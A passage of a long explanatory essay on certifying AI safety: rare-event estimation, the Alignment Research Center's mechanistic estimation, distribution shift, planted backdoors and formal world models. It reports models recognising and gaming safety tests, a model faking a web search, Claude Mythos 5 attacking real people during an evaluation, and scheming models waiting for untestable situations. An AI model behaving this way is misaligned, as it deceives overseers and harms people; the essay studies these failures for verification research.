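Two of the methods used importance sampling to make the target token more common. One treated each position in the input separately, while the other used a Markov chain to move through possible inputs. The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The better of these two split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. It could then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

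The two importance sampling methods gave the best estimates. The one that treated positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the one that used a random walk did better on the larger ones. Splitting the activations came third, ahead of a simple Gaussian extrapolation that was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the reference values of other tokens. A verifier of a real system would have no such reference values for comparable failures.

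Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the rare output, which may be infeasible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but if we assume that the hash behaves randomly, the probability of that output is 2⁻²⁵⁶. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests another estimator, based on final-layer activations, over the same range of probabilities and compares it with Wu and Hilton's methods.

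The experiments were far from providing a safety guarantee. The input tokens were independent of each other. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but harmful behaviour by an AI agent usually involves long outputs and actions in the outside world.

### Matching and beating sampling

In 2025 the centre set itself a more precise goal, the *matching sampling principle*. This is a conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same computing time. The estimator receives the weights and an explanation of their structure, which may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The estimator must estimate the answer to a randomly chosen question about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer.

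Matching sampling's accuracy isn't enough for rare failures. If a failure has a small probability p, estimating it from N sampled runs gives an expected squared error of about p/N, while reporting zero gives p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/N. With the computing time of a million runs, an estimator could therefore report zero for every event rarer than one in a million and still match sampling's accuracy. The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimators that match sampling in all cases will greatly outperform it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit, but matching sampling doesn't guarantee this.

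The centre's first successes were on random mathematical problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that compete with sampling on three of them, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT logic puzzle. None of these problems has learned parameters.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that outperforms sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. MLPs are plain neural networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The algorithm approximates the distribution of each layer's values from that of the layer before, without running the network on any input. For example, a ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean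 0 and variance 1 has an average output of about 0.4.

The algorithm describes the distributions with *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Tracking more orders takes more computation but should improve the estimate. The team proved that, at a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

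Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four such layers. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the team has made no serious attempt to optimise them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

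The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLUs with a threshold that the network seldom crosses and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. At a probability of around 2 × 10⁻⁶, where sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, the algorithm's typical error was below 30%. It remained better than all the alternatives down to probabilities of almost 10⁻⁸.

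The proof bounds the average error over randomly drawn weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. A large error is unlikely for a network whose weights are random, but training selects the weights and can create the high-order correlations that the algorithm leaves out. Wu and colleagues call learned networks a key challenge, and a solution will probably need a record of the training process. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the last layer trained. It has also released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a full explanation.

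In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a stronger version of the conjecture, which said that some mechanistic estimator always improves on sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) achieves this speedup for several problems, including random logic puzzles. The counterexample shows that some computations have too little exploitable structure for even this modest improvement, but it leaves the matching sampling principle itself open.

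### Explanations that nobody can check

Even if the principle is true, the explanation may not work as a certificate, because the Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to be able to check its accuracy. Suppose a training program tries many random sets of weights and keeps one that fails unusually often by chance. A program that monitors the search can report the high failure rate, but it has no short proof to give anyone who sees only the finished weights. Making explanations checkable would mean allowing the estimator the time sampling takes multiplied by the number of parameters. For a billion-parameter network, that is a billion times as long as sampling, which the centre doesn't expect to be feasible.

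*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, adds an argument from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that efficient analysis of the code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous algorithm in this way, no estimator could find it by studying the weights alone. The proposed solution is to watch training and record each structure as it forms.

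An auditor would then need access to the whole training run or have to trust the developer's record of it. The same account says that an estimator based on presumed independence "could have terrible performance" and that the centre doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of turning structure into useful explanations. It predicts that a better explanation will always exist when a heuristic estimate fails, but this would help a regulator only if someone found that explanation before the system caused harm.

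### What more computing time buys

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends asymptotic estimates by arguing that trust in them rises steadily with computation. She gives the example of a bound that would be certain after a long enough run and adds, "We currently expect this bound to be at 1% likelihood."

She is partly right about the two-mode example, since the chance that the walk has missed the harmful mode falls with every step. But the typical error doesn't fall steadily. At the start, every run's estimate is zero, so the error is one percentage point. After a million steps, the root-mean-square error is about 4.6 points, because a few runs now have estimates that are far too high. It drops below one point again only after about 200 million steps. Overestimates matter less for safety, but they show that more computation doesn't always make an estimate more accurate.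 The same can happen with heuristic estimates, as Wu and colleagues found in narrow networks, where tracking higher-order cumulants sometimes made the results worse.

How much an auditor should trust a long run without harm depends on how likely the walk is to enter a harmful mode at each step, if one exists, and that probability is unknown. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that a harmful mode exists, and the walk would enter it with probability 10⁻⁸ per step. After a million steps without harm, the odds are still almost even. After a billion, the probability that the mode exists falls to about 0.005%. But if the walk would enter the mode with probability 10⁻¹² per step, a billion steps without harm leave the odds almost unchanged. The auditor sees the same output in both cases, an estimate of zero after a billion steps.

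High estimates can be more informative than low ones. Importance sampling and standard multilevel splitting, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, never give a negative estimate and are correct on average. Such an estimator can exceed 100 times the true value at most 1% of the time, because otherwise its average would be too high. An estimate of 1% therefore shows, with 99% confidence, that the true failure probability is at least 0.01%. No similar argument gives an upper limit, because such an estimator can miss a failure mode almost every time, as with the cart's frozen sensor. A regulator could use a high estimate to justify stopping a deployment, but would need an upper limit to approve it.

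## Adversaries and changes between testing and deployment

Random samples can give a regulator an upper limit on the probability of failure, but only for new cases from the same distribution as the samples. In practice, the weather changes, users find new uses for a product, and attackers choose inputs that make the system fail.

### Every case or a typical case

Suppose the cart accepts 64-bit radio commands, and a bug makes exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible commands disable the steering. A tester who sends a billion random commands will almost certainly miss it, and can then claim with 95% confidence that a random command has at most a three-in-a-billion chance of disabling the steering. The real chance is far lower, but anyone who knows the command can disable the steering every time.

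A proof of safety must cover every input in the model, so none exists here, while a statistical certificate covers only a typical draw from the tested distribution. More tests lower the certified limit on the fraction of commands that fail, but the certificate extends to all commands only once that limit is below one command's share of the total. This would take 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests, three times as many as trying each command once.

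If the only threat is random interference, the statistical claim is more useful than the failed proof. The failed proof shows only that a bad command exists, and noise will practically never produce it.

### Correcting for a changed distribution

If deployment differs from testing by a known amount, the developer can correct the bound. There are two standard corrections.

One correction uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose tests bound the failure probability at 10⁻⁶, and the total variation distance between testing and deployment is 0.01. Failure is an event, so its probability can be at most 0.01 higher in deployment. The corrected bound is 0.010001, or about 1%, which is about 10,000 times the tested bound. This worst case can occur if 1% of trips in deployment are on ice, which never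 occurred in testing, and the cart always fails on ice. More tests without ice can't lower the bound below 1%.

The other correction assumes that no case is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in testing, so failures are at most κ times as likely too. If storms hit one trip in a million during testing and one in 10,000 in deployment, and nothing else changes, κ is about 100 and the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. More testing does help here, since about 300 million clean runs, instead of three million, would bring the corrected bound back to 10⁻⁶. But no κ can account for the ice, because it had probability zero in testing and any multiple of zero is zero.

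A developer can also combine the two. If κ = 100 holds for all but 0.1% of trips, the bound is 100 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001, or 0.11%.

The arithmetic is easy, but the developer has to justify the 0.01 or the 100 before seeing the deployment. Releasing the system can itself change the distribution. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers becoming more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. They expect such changes to be routine, because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

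### How optimisation finds rare failures

Suppose a planner chooses routes for the cart, and one in a million random routes has a flaw that gives it a very high score in the scoring program but sends the cart off a loading dock. Tests on random routes would correctly put the failure probability at 10⁻⁶. In use, however, the planner compares many random routes and takes the one with the highest score.

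| Routes compared | Chance that the chosen route is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Choosing the best of N random routes makes no route more than N times as likely to be chosen, so κ equals N. A developer who limits the planner to 1,000 routes can therefore still claim a bound of 0.1%. The planner can also pick at random from the best 1% of all routes, which fixes κ at 100, but it will usually miss the very best ones.

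More capable planners work out what the scoring program rewards and construct a route accordingly, instead of searching at random, so they may reach the flawed route in a few steps. If the tests sampled N routes with equal probability, a planner that always picks one of them makes that route N times as likely as it was in the tests. With 50 two-way junctions, N is 2⁵⁰. No fixed κ is safe to assume for such a planner, and the assumption becomes less safe as the planner becomes more capable.

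Human attackers have the same advantage. If one random query in a million makes a chatbot misbehave, three million queries give an attacker a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a popular chatbot may receive that many within hours of its release. The attacker can then reuse the query or publish it, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes common. Attackers can also start with knowledge that testers lack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant flaws in a model that no feasible amount of querying will reveal.

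A defender can sometimes remove a planted flaw without finding it. A 2025 follow-up by Goldwasser and others, cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), studies this. One method is to randomise the queries. Suppose a network should multiply any six-digit number by seven and keep the last six digits, but it gives wrong answers for ten of the million possible inputs. To get the answer for an input x, a program draws a secret random number r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is uniformly random, so the chance that either hits a bad input is at most 20 in a million, whichever x the attacker picks. A statistical claim about random inputs thus becomes a claim about every input. This works because multiplication lets the program recover the answer for x from the answers to two random queries. Nobody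 knows how to randomise a picture of a pedestrian in this way.

### Models that recognise tests

If the AI system itself can recognise a test, it can behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards. The number of clean test runs is then no evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

Current models are good at recognising tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of 300,000 real conversations. The total variation distance between each group and real use is at least the difference between these rates, which is 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93. After the standard correction, even a perfect test record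 could not guarantee a failure rate below about 93% in real use.

The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. But a model that recognises a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, therefore examined both whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so unprompted (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In Williams's data, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in 27% of tests for scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations.

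Newer models much more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

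Given the 96% figure, a developer who wants to treat test runs as random draws from deployment has to show that Mythos 5.2 has this suspicion equally often in real use, or that the suspicion makes no difference to what it does. We can't tell from the figure alone whether the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it could be just as suspicious in its ordinary work, or whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

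In some experiments, signs of being tested made a large difference to a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, a tester whose setup reveals that it is a test would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

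*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

Tests can also overstate a model's failure rate, which is inconvenient for the developer but not dangerous. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong objective shifted them substantially in the opposite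 direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

Developers don't always publish enough to tell which way the error goes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic published no such estimate for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's tools linked the model's internal awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. An auditor can't derive a correction from this figure without knowing whether the awareness made those choices safer.

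A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task, by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, an attack would harm real people. The team advises evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model says it believes the situation is simulated.

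More realistic tests help, but a test of a possibly dangerous system has to be safe, so the system must have less power to do harm than in real use. This difference is hard to remove, and a scheming model could exploit it without recognising every test. It could behave well until it saw a situation that no safe test could contain, and which therefore has probability zero in testing.

### Drawing the samples from real use

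The most direct response is to sample from deployment itself. If an operator inspects 3,000 random cases from last month and finds no failures, they can claim with 95% confidence that last month's failure rate was below 0.1%. They don't have to guess how the distribution changed. But the claim covers only last month, and any harm has already happened, so the method suits frequent, minor failures better than catastrophes.

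Williams and colleagues do something similar before a model's release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the resulting transcripts as tests, about the same as for real conversations. The team used this method to forecast how often three models in the GPT-5 series would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

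The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The misbehaviour was using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and it occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. Without those, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This doesn't justify setting κ to 2.5, because the figure comes from 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and κ has to hold for every kind.

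Replaying old conversations is also unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. And old conversations don't contain the attacks people will invent for the new model or the uses that only its new abilities make possible.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests over the internet. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one long-running model after safety incidents. It then built new tests from those incidents, and it recommends that tests match the distribution and length of real runs. For coding agents, Williams's team had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When another model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitator the original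 conversation, a copy of the code and other aids, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't bound the total variation distance, because a better detector, possibly the agent under test, might still find a difference.

### Bounds over a set of distributions

In *distributionally robust* methods, the developer defines a set of distributions around the tested one and computes the highest failure probability under any of them, instead of trying to predict the deployment distribution. The two standard corrections are examples, with the set defined by total variation or by κ.

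Other sets allow a few cases to become much more likely, as long as most don't. A case's *likelihood ratio* is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing. This ratio averages 1 over the tested distribution. If its standard deviation there is at most 1, a failure probability of p in testing can grow to at most about p + √p in deployment, so a tested bound of 10⁻⁶ becomes a deployment bound of about 10⁻³. To get a deployment bound of 10⁻⁶, the developer would need a tested bound of about 10⁻¹², which requires about three trillion test runs without a failure.

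A robust bound holds even if an adversary chooses the distribution from the bound's set. This protects against an adversary with limited influence, such as a supplier who can change a small share of the training data for a weather forecast. It doesn't help against someone who types the input, because that person can choose an input that makes the system fail every time. A set that includes this possibility has a worst-case failure probability of 100%.

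### Conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to put a margin around a forecast. Suppose a program forecasts the gusts in the yard, and we have recorded its errors on 999 past forecasts. As with the strip around the cart's path, a new error from the same distribution has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding all the recorded ones, so the largest recorded error gives a margin that holds with at least 99.9% probability.

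If the distribution changes, a weighted version of the method can count each recorded case in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the case is in deployment than in testing. Suppose storms are 100 times likelier in deployment, and all 999 recorded gusts are from calm days. When a storm arrives, it has a weight of 100 out of about 1,099, or 9%. The method then can't give a finite 99% margin, so it returns an infinite one. This is correct because the program has no data on storms, but the developer must know the likelihood ratios to get this result.

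An adaptive version needs no ratios. It widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each hit. With a target miss rate of 1% and suitable settings, at most 2% of 10,000 forecasts miss, even if an adversary chooses the weather. This guarantee requires no assumption about distributions, but it covers only the average over time. All 200 permitted misses could fall in the same storm. The method also widens the margin only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss destroys the cart.

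### Searching for the worst choice

If an adversary picks individual inputs, the verifier can check the worst case over every input the adversary could pick. Suppose an attacker can falsify the cart's measured position by up to two metres. The cart steers back by half the measured distance, so the error shifts its next position by at most one metre. If gusts push it by at most four metres, it ends up at most 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 metres from the centre line, which is just inside the safe region. This argument uses no probabilities or κ, and it holds however the attacker chooses the false readings, even if they watch the cart and know the proof.

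Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. Choosing the set is difficult. If it contains everything a person could physically do, someone can always jump in front of the cart, so no useful cart is safe. With any smaller set, the guarantee depends on an assumption about what people will do.

The search must also be exhaustive, as it is in branch-and-bound. Trying only a sample of attacks gives no upper limit on what a better attack could do, as with the forklift driver's strategies.

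### Attacks outside the modelled actions

Proofs cover only the attacks in the model. The proof about the cart assumes that the attacker can falsify the cart's position by at most two metres. If the attacker can falsify it by three, the cart can end up 10.5 metres from the centre line. The proof also doesn't cover someone cutting the steering cable. Similarly, Anthropic's proofs that certain software libraries never crash cover only inputs under 64 megabytes on an idealised processor, so they don't protect against a larger file or an attack that exploits the hardware.

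Operators can sometimes enforce such limits. A program can reject files over 64 megabytes, and a second position sensor can stop the cart when the two readings differ by more than two metres. Assumptions about a whole distribution are harder to enforce. An operator can keep the cart indoors during storms, but can't check whether each incoming command is typical.

A planner that must prove its plans safe can also exploit the model's limits. If one plan in a million passes only because the model leaves out some physical effect, a planner that compares ten million verified plans will almost certainly find such a plan. It will choose that plan if the omission also makes the plan look cheaper or faster than the others.

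## When the world model or the specification is wrong

A model's assumptions can also fail without an attacker. If the proof about the cart assumes that a gust pushes it at most five metres, and a real gust pushes it eight, the cart may leave the safe region. Every certificate computed from a world model has this weakness, including a PAC guarantee from a simulator. The value of a stronger certificate therefore depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and on what happens if it is.

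### A chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a controller provably meets its specification for n steps, and that the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The controller then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. So for a 17-minute trip, a proof that the cart never leaves the region would guarantee only a 37% probability that it stays inside. Raising that to 99.9% would require an ε of one in a million.

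The formula is valid only if ε limits the chance of an error in each second given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error in each second, every trip could contain exactly one error, at a second that varies from trip to trip, and the guarantee would be 0%.

In other ways the formula is pessimistic. It counts every error as a failure, although most errors in a wind model do no harm. It also assumes a new chance of error every second, but many errors are permanent. If the developer has misjudged the grip of the tyres, the model is wrong from the first second. A 0.1% chance of such a mistake leaves a 99.9% guarantee, however long the trip is.

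Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying the system for a short period at a time and shutting it down safely if the next verification fails. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee for a ten-second period is 99%. Over a hundred such periods in a row, it falls back to 37%, unless the developer uses the cart's latest observations to correct the model between periods.

### Total risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

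P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument was probably flawed.

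One in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and a paper can be flawed without deserving retraction. They divide the possible flaws into inadequate theories, inadequate models and wrong calculations. Calculation errors are common; one study they cite found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all calculation errors, but it doesn't show that the theory or the model is adequate.

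Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cart's world model is wrong, and a 10% chance of harm if it is. Model error then adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, regardless of the certificate.

| Certified bound on the probability of harm | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.199% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1001% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1000% |
| 0 (proof that harm is impossible in the model) | 0.1000% |

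A developer with a 1% bound should look for a better certificate, since the chance that the world model is wrong contributes less than a tenth of the total risk. With a bound of 10⁻⁶, it contributes nearly all of the risk, and the money would be better spent on measuring the wind. Replacing that bound with a perfect proof would lower the total risk by about one in a million, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it by about 500 in a million.

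A proof's extra strength matters more when the model is very reliable, as it often is for software. An accurate model of a processor is much easier to write than an accurate model of the weather. If model error contributed only 10⁻⁸ to the risk, replacing a statistical bound of 10⁻⁶ with a proof would reduce the total risk about a hundredfold. A proof also helps if an adversary chooses the inputs, because the statistical bound may not apply to them.

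The calculation also changes if the system runs many times. Suppose the bounds are per trip, the carts make a million trips, and even one failure would be a disaster. If the model is wrong, a 10% failure rate per trip makes a failure almost certain, so model error now contributes 1% to the total chance of at least one failure. If the model is right, a bound of 10⁻⁶ per trip allows a 63% chance of at least one failure, while 10⁻⁹ allows only 0.1%. The total chance is about 64% with the weaker certificate and 1.1% with the stronger one. Before deciding that a bound is low enough, a developer has to express it for the whole period in which harm must not occur.

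Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If two teams each build a model with a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both models are wrong is 0.01%. The cart's total risk per trip would then fall from about 0.1% to about 0.001%. But two teams that rely on the same weather records would probably make some of the same mistakes, as the teams that wrote separate versions of a program did.

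### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, who accused advocates of promising zero failure, bases most of his case on the difficulty of modelling the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that certain bugs could not make its onboard software fail, but they had not proved anything about the landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

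Dickson also argues that a model can't predict anything without detailed data about the current state of the world, which are often harder to get than the model itself. His main example is biology. He writes that determining whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do.

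Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a more general objection to the three-part scheme of world model, specification and verifier: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time on direct threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

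Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model only has to be a sound overapproximation of the world, not an exact copy. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the present, because the verifier can start from a range of possible states. She argues that one could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

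This check takes much less work than simulating a body, but it addresses a narrower question. The position paper's goal is to block sequences that could help to produce toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, and a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too. Ammann acknowledges this and says the complete defence she has in mind, which includes a stock of antibodies against each dangerous protein, is beyond current capabilities.

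In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark wanted DNA synthesisers to make only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The proof would cover the machine, and experts would decide by ordinary means which sequences are safe. This is feasible because the proof no longer has to cover the biology, which is the hardest part of the world model. It also fits Hatfield-Dodds's description of a problem that has moved, in this case to the experts, which may be a better place for it.

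Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator can challenge a written limit on gusts more easily than an assumption hidden in training data. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it might approve, while an AI system needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it picks. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

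### How an overapproximation stops being useful

Hatfield-Dodds denies that anyone can produce sound overapproximations that still prove something useful about such systems. The cart shows what can go wrong. It actually halves its distance from the centre line every second, so if it starts on the line and gusts push it by at most four metres each second, it always stays within eight metres of the line. But if the developer isn't sure how well the steering works on wet ground, a cautious model will allow a larger share of the distance to remain after each correction.

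| Largest share that may remain | Furthest position after 3 s | After 10 s | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the truth) | 7 m | 8.0 m | 8 m |
| 60% | 7.8 m | 9.9 m | 10 m |
| 80% | 9.8 m | 17.9 m | 20 m |
| 100% (steering may do nothing) | 12 m | 40 m | No limit |

All four models are sound, since each allows what the cart actually does. With 60%, the verifier can still only just prove that the cart stays within ten metres. With 80%, it can prove this only for the first three seconds, and with 100%, only for the first two. The cart is equally safe in every row, but the 80% and 100% models allow too many other behaviours for the verifier to prove it for longer.

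The range can grow even if the model is exact, because verifiers simplify the sets of states they track. Suppose a system's two state variables rotate by 45 degrees at each step, like the coordinates of a point on a turning wheel, and the developer knows each one to within a centimetre. A simple verifier encloses the possible states in an upright square. After each rotation, the corners stick out, so the verifier draws a new upright square 1.41 times as wide. After 20 steps, the square is 1,024 times its original width and the verifier calculates an uncertainty of about ten metres, although the true uncertainty never exceeds 1.41 centimetres. Tracking the rotated shape instead solves the problem here, but can take far more computation when there are many variables.

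In a chaotic system, small differences really do grow, so even a better verifier cannot avoid the growing uncertainty. If differences double every second, an uncertainty of one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten seconds. Ammann is therefore right that a range of starting states can be enough, provided the system keeps the range small, as the cart's steering does. Dickson's demand for precise data is justified when the system amplifies differences.

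Ammann limits her claim accordingly. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates call the approach feasible because it covers well-understood, closed domains, and important because advanced AI urgently needs guarantees. The most worrying systems are mostly outside those domains. One commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message below a certain length can harm a person psychologically, but admitted that nobody knows the right length.

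Someone also has to show that an overapproximation is sound. A proof can show that a simple model allows everything a detailed model does, but not that gusts in the real yard stay below five metres. The evidence for that is a record of past gusts, or physical reasoning that itself rests on measurements. Even five weeks of independent measurements without a stronger gust would support only a PAC guarantee, with 95% confidence, that such gusts occur in fewer than one second in a million. The position paper's most ambitious option is to derive models from the laws of physics. But the paper concedes that even perfect physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

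### Learned models with a measured error

If people can't write an accurate model by hand, an AI system may be able to learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how such a model could support guarantees. The system compresses its observations into a simpler set of states that a verifier can analyse. The *abstraction error* measures how far the compressed model's predictions can differ from what really happens. Delgrange cites earlier work on learning models whose abstraction error can be estimated.

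A measured error could replace the guess for ε in the position paper's formula. Suppose that in every state, the model's probabilities for the next step are within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the real ones. Then the model's estimate of the probability of harm within ten steps is off by at most about one percentage point. Over 1,000 steps it could be off by up to about 63 percentage points, so longer plans need a much smaller error per step.

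According to Delgrange, current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the system has explored every state. Neither assumption holds for long if the system keeps learning. In his example, a delivery robot trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. A low average error in the corridor doesn't show that the model is accurate on the shortcut, which a planner looking for the fastest route is likely to choose.

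Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for each part of the environment and updating it as the robot drives. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it, and the robot would plan less far ahead where its model was unreliable. He also wants to build on *safe policy improvement*, a method that keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new controller only if it is provably better under all of them. So far this method needs a lot of data and works mainly in small, finite problems. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own, so it remains open whether the error estimates can be both reliable and low enough to be useful.

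### Run-time monitors and backup controllers

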